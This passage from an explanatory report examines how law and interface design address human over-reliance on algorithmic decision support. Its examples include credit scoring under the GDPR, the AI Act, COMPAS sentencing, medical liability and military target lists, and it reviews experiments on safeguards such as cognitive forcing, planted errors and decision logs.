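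The judgment does not define how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. If a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants who fall below its cut-off, the score clearly plays a determining role on the Court's reasoning. If its staff study payslips and refuse only 110, it probably doesn't. If the bank refuses 170, the case could be argued either way, and the bank might be tempted to accept a few low scorers just to look independent.

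As with the judge's agreement in the Wisconsin pretrial trial, a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. If staff who never saw the scores would have refused 150 of the 200 anyway, the score may have changed only 46 outcomes. But an applicant can't find out what her bank would have done without the score, so a test based on the visible pattern of refusals is much easier for her to use.

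The ruling is also difficult for credit agencies, because their duties depend on how their customers use the scores. The same score could count as a decision when it goes to a bank with a strict cut-off, but only as information when a landlord who interviews every applicant receives it.

### What the person can ask to have explained

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person scored can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. But the information the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

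An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not understand them. The agency has to explain in plain language which of her data it used and how. If the Austrian court confirms that there were two results, the agency must also explain why the one it gave her differed from the one behind the refusal.

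The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. She could then correct a wrong date or argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10. But this explanation would not show how many other reliable customers the cut-off excludes, which a regulator would need to know.

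If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the new wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would give companies more certainty, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

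The change may not become law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that a draft by the member states no longer included it. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and Article 22 is not among the GDPR amendments listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. For now, the existing text applies. Even the Commission's version would keep the words "based solely on automated processing", so the SCHUFA reasoning would probably still hold.

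Lawmakers can also avoid having to distinguish advice from decisions by covering both. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, points to the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. The directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support, so a driver does not have to prove that a manager merely followed the software.

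### The AI Act and the overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly targets decision support. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, assistance to judges and the dispatch of emergency services, so it would cover the ambulance software from the first example. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but software that profiles people can never use this exemption. A supplier seeking the exemption therefore faces much the same question as the judges in the SCHUFA case, which is how much the output determines the decision.

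Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

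These duties concern what an overseer is able to do, and Article 14 does not specify how many of the system's errors she has to catch. A clinic could give its radiologists a course on automation bias and a clear override button, and they might still accept most of the wrong suggestions, as the less experienced readers did in the mammography experiment. The right to override also does little for an overseer who isn't shown an option. The dispatcher can reject all three ambulances on her screen, but nothing in Article 14 expressly requires the software to show her the other twenty. She would have a better argument under the duty to make the system's limits understandable, since a filter that hides vehicles at the hospital is one of those limits.

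The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police later use an army's software to find suspects, that civilian use falls under the Act. An officer in an EU army who uses software to choose a target could therefore have fewer legal safeguards against automation bias than an official who uses software to assess a benefit claim.

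### Loomis and the written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing court to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, commercial software that rated him at high risk of reoffending. He received six years in prison and appealed, partly because the software's developer would not reveal how it weighed the factors.

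The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public records. The court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every score to come with written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as too risky.

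Both courts cared whether the score determined the outcome, but they relied on different evidence. The SCHUFA ruling rested on what banks did across many applications. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the state's Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and one case cannot show a pattern.

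In 2021, Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested whether the Wisconsin warnings change decisions. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew who had gone on to reoffend. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not whether they granted bail, and did not make them better at identifying who reoffended. Neither simplifying the wording nor telling participants that the software was not very accurate made much difference.

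Unlike the participants, judges see many scores and might learn from a warning over time. A judge can do little with a general warning, though, because it does not show whether the score in front of her is too high or too low. Information about reliability can still influence people who can check the advice themselves, as it did with the West Point cadets.

### When the advice harms a patient

In American law, a doctor who injures a patient is usually liable for negligence only if her treatment fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to medical AI. The table shows the combinations that end in harm.

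| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Standard treatment, right for this patient | Rejected it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Rejected it | No |

Whether the doctor followed the software does not by itself affect her liability. She is safest if she gives standard treatment every time, so she has a legal reason to ignore the AI in the last row, where it could have helped most. This would change if following such software became part of the standard of care.

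Jurors may be more likely to hold a doctor liable for missing something that an AI found. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. If radiologists expect this reaction, they may follow up flags they consider false, which takes up other patients' time and puts them through unnecessary tests.

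Patients may also be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

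A doctor's approval does not necessarily protect the manufacturer. If a defect and another person's mistake both caused the injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient, though it may try to recover some of the compensation from that person. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so someone refused a loan because of a faulty credit score would have to rely on other laws.

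### The SCHUFA reasoning and a target list

The GDPR does not apply to military targeting in Gaza or Iran, but the SCHUFA reasoning can be compared with what is known about target lists. Lavender rated people automatically, according to the Israeli officers, and a strike is a significant effect. The remaining question is how strongly the army relied on the rating. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on a name and checked only that it belonged to a man, as one officer said, then under the Court's reasoning, the rating would itself be a decision. If analysts examined the evidence independently and often rejected names, as the IDF's description of its procedures implies they could, the rating would be closer to advice. The share of names they rejected, together with a check of some approved names, would help show how much they relied on it.

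The comparison is clearest when the software leaves something out. If software marks buildings that show signs of civilians, and an army treats nearly every unmarked building as empty, then leaving a building unmarked is itself a decision under the Court's reasoning. Whoever set the cut-off for the marks would then have to explain it.

The gap in protection that worried the Court could also occur here. An officer who approves a name may not know why it is on the list, while the people who built the software can say that officers make the decisions. Treating the list as a decision would make someone else accountable for it too, and the officer would keep her own duties under the law of armed conflict.

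The remedies are harder to apply to military targeting. A loan applicant learns of the bank's refusal and can object, but a man on a target list does not know he is on it. The Austrian case offers a partial substitute, because it allows a court or authority to examine information that the person affected may not see. An inspector with security clearance could take a sample of names and ask which change in the data would have kept each man off the list. If some men would not have been listed without a phone that a relative had recently given them, the army would know that its reviewers needed to check for such phones.

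## Which safeguards in design and procedure work

An inspector who finds that reviewers overlook borrowed phones still has to change how the reviewers work. Remedies can change the list or what the operator does with it. Researchers have mostly tested the second kind, usually on volunteers doing simple tasks.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an operator records her own answer before seeing the system's, she cannot anchor on the system's answer. Her record also shows what she would have done alone, which approval rates don't show.

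Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to see it. Researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt people and push them to think.

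| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

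Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also led people to reject some good advice. The table implies that when the AI was right, people using these designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. On these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if more than a fifth of the AI's suggestions are wrong. But if a mistake does ten times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right, forcing is worthwhile if more than about one suggestion in 40 is wrong.

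People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others. An officer who dislikes the extra step may type "agree" in the box.

Deciding first also requires evidence that a person can judge unaided, which an analyst facing thousands of phone records does not have. The system could instead show her the relevant evidence and withhold its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence did significantly worse than they would have alone. The largest drop would take a person from being right 70% of the time to about 52%. The drops were not significant when raters saw no verdict or only the verdict, but one of these was almost as large as the smallest significant drop. Withholding the verdict therefore looks promising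 but unproven.

### Questions about the system's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

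The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. But users found the what-if questions more helpful, so an army that asks its officers which safeguard they prefer may choose a weaker one.

For a strike, such a question might be "What does this plan assume about who uses the building?" At Minab, an honest answer would have been that the plan assumed the old label was still correct. But an officer who has to answer the same question 80 times an hour will probably stop thinking about it.

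Some evidence supports other forms of questioning. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. Quan and Chin tested an assistant that gave people summaries and, after each one, asked what they still needed to know. People's choices improved, but either the summaries or the questions could have helped.

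Sivaraman and colleagues gave 25 doctors several kinds of information about sepsis cases, including unusual features of the patient and what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information prompted different reasoning, such as considering alternatives or resolving contradictions. The doctors thought aloud as they worked, so the study shows how the information influenced them but not whether it improved their decisions.

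### Requiring an opposing option

A second option gives the operator something to compare with the recommendation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a form of help called Top-2, which offers two answers. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, Top-2 raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

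The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance. But when the AI was wrong, people did no worse with its help than without it, whereas in the meal experiment people did much worse when given wrong advice.

An army could require every list of strike plans to include waiting or not attacking, with an estimate of what the army would lose by doing so. The alternative has to be serious, because a hopeless plan that staff add to satisfy the rule may act as a decoy and make the recommended plan look better.

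### Showing what the filter removed

The ambulance screen could show one more line: "20 hidden: 9 not free, 5 without a paramedic, 6 too far. Fastest hidden: number 17, five minutes, at hospital." The dispatcher could read it in a few seconds and then radio number 17.

Letting people look beyond a list can also reduce accuracy, as the "Other" option did in the experiment with distorted pictures. But that option came with no explanation of why anything had been left out, while the line on the ambulance screen gives the dispatcher a specific fact to check.

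Sampling people below the cut-off to measure missed cases takes a lot of work. In the earlier invented example, 98,110 people fall below the stricter cut-off, and 100 of them are members. Ten reviewers would need more than six days to check a random sample of 1,000. They would find one member on average, with a 36% chance of finding none.

Sampling from just below the cut-off takes less work. The looser cut-off adds 2,050 people, 70 of them members, so reviewing 200 cases from this group would take just over a day and find about seven members. This sample would miss members with very low scores, such as those who use couriers, so the agency needs cases both from just below the cut-off and from the whole remaining population.

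If the software selects people to attack, checking a random sample of those it didn't select can add new targets, including some by mistake. Such a check is easier to defend when the software instead marks houses that show signs of civilians. If staff check 300 random unmarked houses and find them all empty, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unmarked houses are occupied.

### Changing the order and the weights

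In their 2017 search experiments, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues also tested ways to weaken the effect of biased rankings. An alert about the bias reduced the shift in voting preferences from 39% to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. Only alternating the results for the two candidates eliminated the shift.

Alternation suits a contest between two sides, but a ranking of 1,890 suspects contains useful information, and a random order would waste reviewers' time on weak cases. Software could group people with similar scores and shuffle the order within each group differently for every reviewer. This loses little information if the scores can't reliably separate a 79 from an 81. The design is reasonable, but the search experiments did not test it on trained staff.

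For the two invented plans, a screen could show that plan A leads until the weight given to harm passes 0.34. A slider would let the commander try her own weights. However, control can increase trust without improving judgement. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. The commander could also move the slider until her favourite plan came first, so the system should record every change.

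### The age and source of each record

A date beside a label helps an officer notice that the label may be outdated, but checking the label may require a new satellite image. If 900 of 1,000 targets carry a red warning, staff will soon ignore the warnings. The software could warn only about entries that conflict with a newer record, as Palantir's tools built after Minab are meant to do, and block approval until somebody resolves the conflict.

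The date should stay on the screen, because an officer may not think to ask for it. Figliè and colleagues compared a chat assistant with a dashboard in an experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers. Participants were faster with the assistant on simpler tasks, but this advantage shrank as tasks became more complex, and neither tool made them consistently more accurate. The researchers recommend combining chat with a visual overview and evidence that users can verify.

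### Planting known errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong AI suggestion may also be more likely to miss one.

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

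*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary screens had a T. Students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, without a significant increase in false alarms, when the test included 50 extra screens that always had a T. This held whether the extra screens were scattered among the rest or grouped in a block where half the screens had a T. With the extra screens, students also spent about 8% longer on screens without a T.

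When students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the planted screens showed each letter. Planting only misidentified tanks may therefore do little to help army officers notice outdated labels or missing families.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that feedback on every case can increase misses, because repeatedly being told that nothing was there teaches people not to expect a target.

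Planted errors also have to look real, because staff who learn to recognise them may score well while missing real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 airport images and, after adjusting for how they had chosen the images, found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

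Scores also take time to become reliable. If an officer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In operational use, the software must prevent a planted target from reaching a weapon, even if everyone approves it.

### Limiting approvals per hour

A limit of 12 approvals an hour for each officer, instead of the 80 that one officer reported with Maven, would allow five minutes for each target. Ten officers could still review 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Commanders would have to assign more reviewers or accept fewer targets, instead of asking the same people to work faster.

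People do not necessarily use the time a limit gives them. Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem of missed rare targets. But the 30-second wait in the meal experiment was one of the designs that helped, perhaps because people could study the picture while they waited. An army would do better to combine a limit with a specific check, such as opening a recent image and one independent source.

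### What a log has to record

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need to know what was on the screen. A log should save the displayed options in order, what the filter removed and why, the model version and settings, the time spent, the files opened and any changes. If a language model wrote the options, the log should also save the model's instructions, the passages it received and the exact text it produced, because running the model again may give a different answer.

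In an invented case, an officer approves a strike on building 214, which turns out to be a clinic.

| Item | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 4.2; a colonel lowered the cut-off from 80 to 70 at 09:10 |
| Options shown, in order | Buildings 214, 198 and 305 |
| Options removed | 17 buildings with images more than 30 days old |
| Text shown for building 214 | "Barracks, score 74" |
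| Changes to the record | Analyst adds "now a clinic" to the source file at 11:40; main display updates at 15:00 |
| Officer's actions | Opens building 214 at 14:02:10, opens no source file, approves at 14:02:48 |
| Workload | 61 approvals in the previous hour |

An investigator who checked only the database the next day would see the word "clinic" and might think that the officer had ignored it. The log shows that her screen still showed "barracks". But the correction had been in the source file for more than two hours, so she could have found it. If the analyst had written the note at 14:30, the officer could not have found it.

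Whether she should have opened the file depends on her orders, her training and the time she had. The log also shows that building 214 was on the list only because the colonel had lowered the cut-off that morning. A log of only the officer's clicks would have left out the colonel's change and made it easy to blame her.

Even a complete log cannot show that someone read a file, only that she opened it. The log would also be valuable to an enemy, so an army has to protect it and control who can see it.

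### What the ICRC and CSET recommend

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes 16 recommendations on military decision support. It asks developers to show users how the system weights its data and how current the data are. It also recommends that users cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that armed forces review afterwards how people responded to it. Armed forces can't do this review properly without a log like the one described above.

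Cross-checking addresses the failure at Minab more directly than a general warning does, provided that the sources are independent, since two databases that copied the same old label would agree even if it were wrong. The recommendations do not specifically call for samples from below the cut-off, changes in list order, planted errors or limits on approvals.

CSET's recommendations focus on training and qualifying operators, certifying units regularly, appointing officers responsible for AI and recording incidents. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. Certification would be more informative if it included planted errors, since a written exam cannot show whether an officer will spot a wrong label at the end of a shift.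 Incident records are useful but include only mistakes that someone has discovered.

The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points. In a 2024 article on the ICRC's blog, Zhou and Greipl link the growing pace of operations to the risk that people approve a system's output without scrutiny.

### When delay costs more lives than checking saves

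The obvious objection is that these remedies take time, and delay can also kill. A check saves lives on balance if

e × c × h > d

Here e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the check catches, h is the number of deaths each error would cause, and d is the average number of deaths the delay causes per target. Suppose 2% of targets are wrong, the check catches half of them, and each mistaken strike would kill eight people. The check then prevents an average of 0.08 deaths per target, so it is worthwhile unless the delay causes more than about one death for every 12 or 13 targets.

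A five-minute check on a crew about to fire rockets at a town could easily fail this test, while a check on a building that will still be there tomorrow would usually pass. At the ambulance desk, even 30 seconds may matter to a patient whose heart has stopped, so the extra line about hidden vehicles is a better remedy than a forced wait.

The formula doesn't count good suggestions that people reject because of a check. These rejections matter more when the system is better than its reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone did worse than an AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they followed some wrong advice but caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice. Making such reviewers distrust every suggestion could reduce their accuracy.

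Armies can avoid much of the delay by checking planned targets before a war starts. The Minab compound had probably been on a target list for years, so someone could have looked for newer images long before there was any hurry.

Faster software could also give officers more time to check targets during a war, but Wavell Room, a British military site, doubts that speeding up the earlier steps is enough to make this happen. If software saves ten minutes on each target, a commander can use them for verification or for finding more targets. Officers will get the extra time for checking only if the commander reserves it and does not raise the number of targets expected each day.
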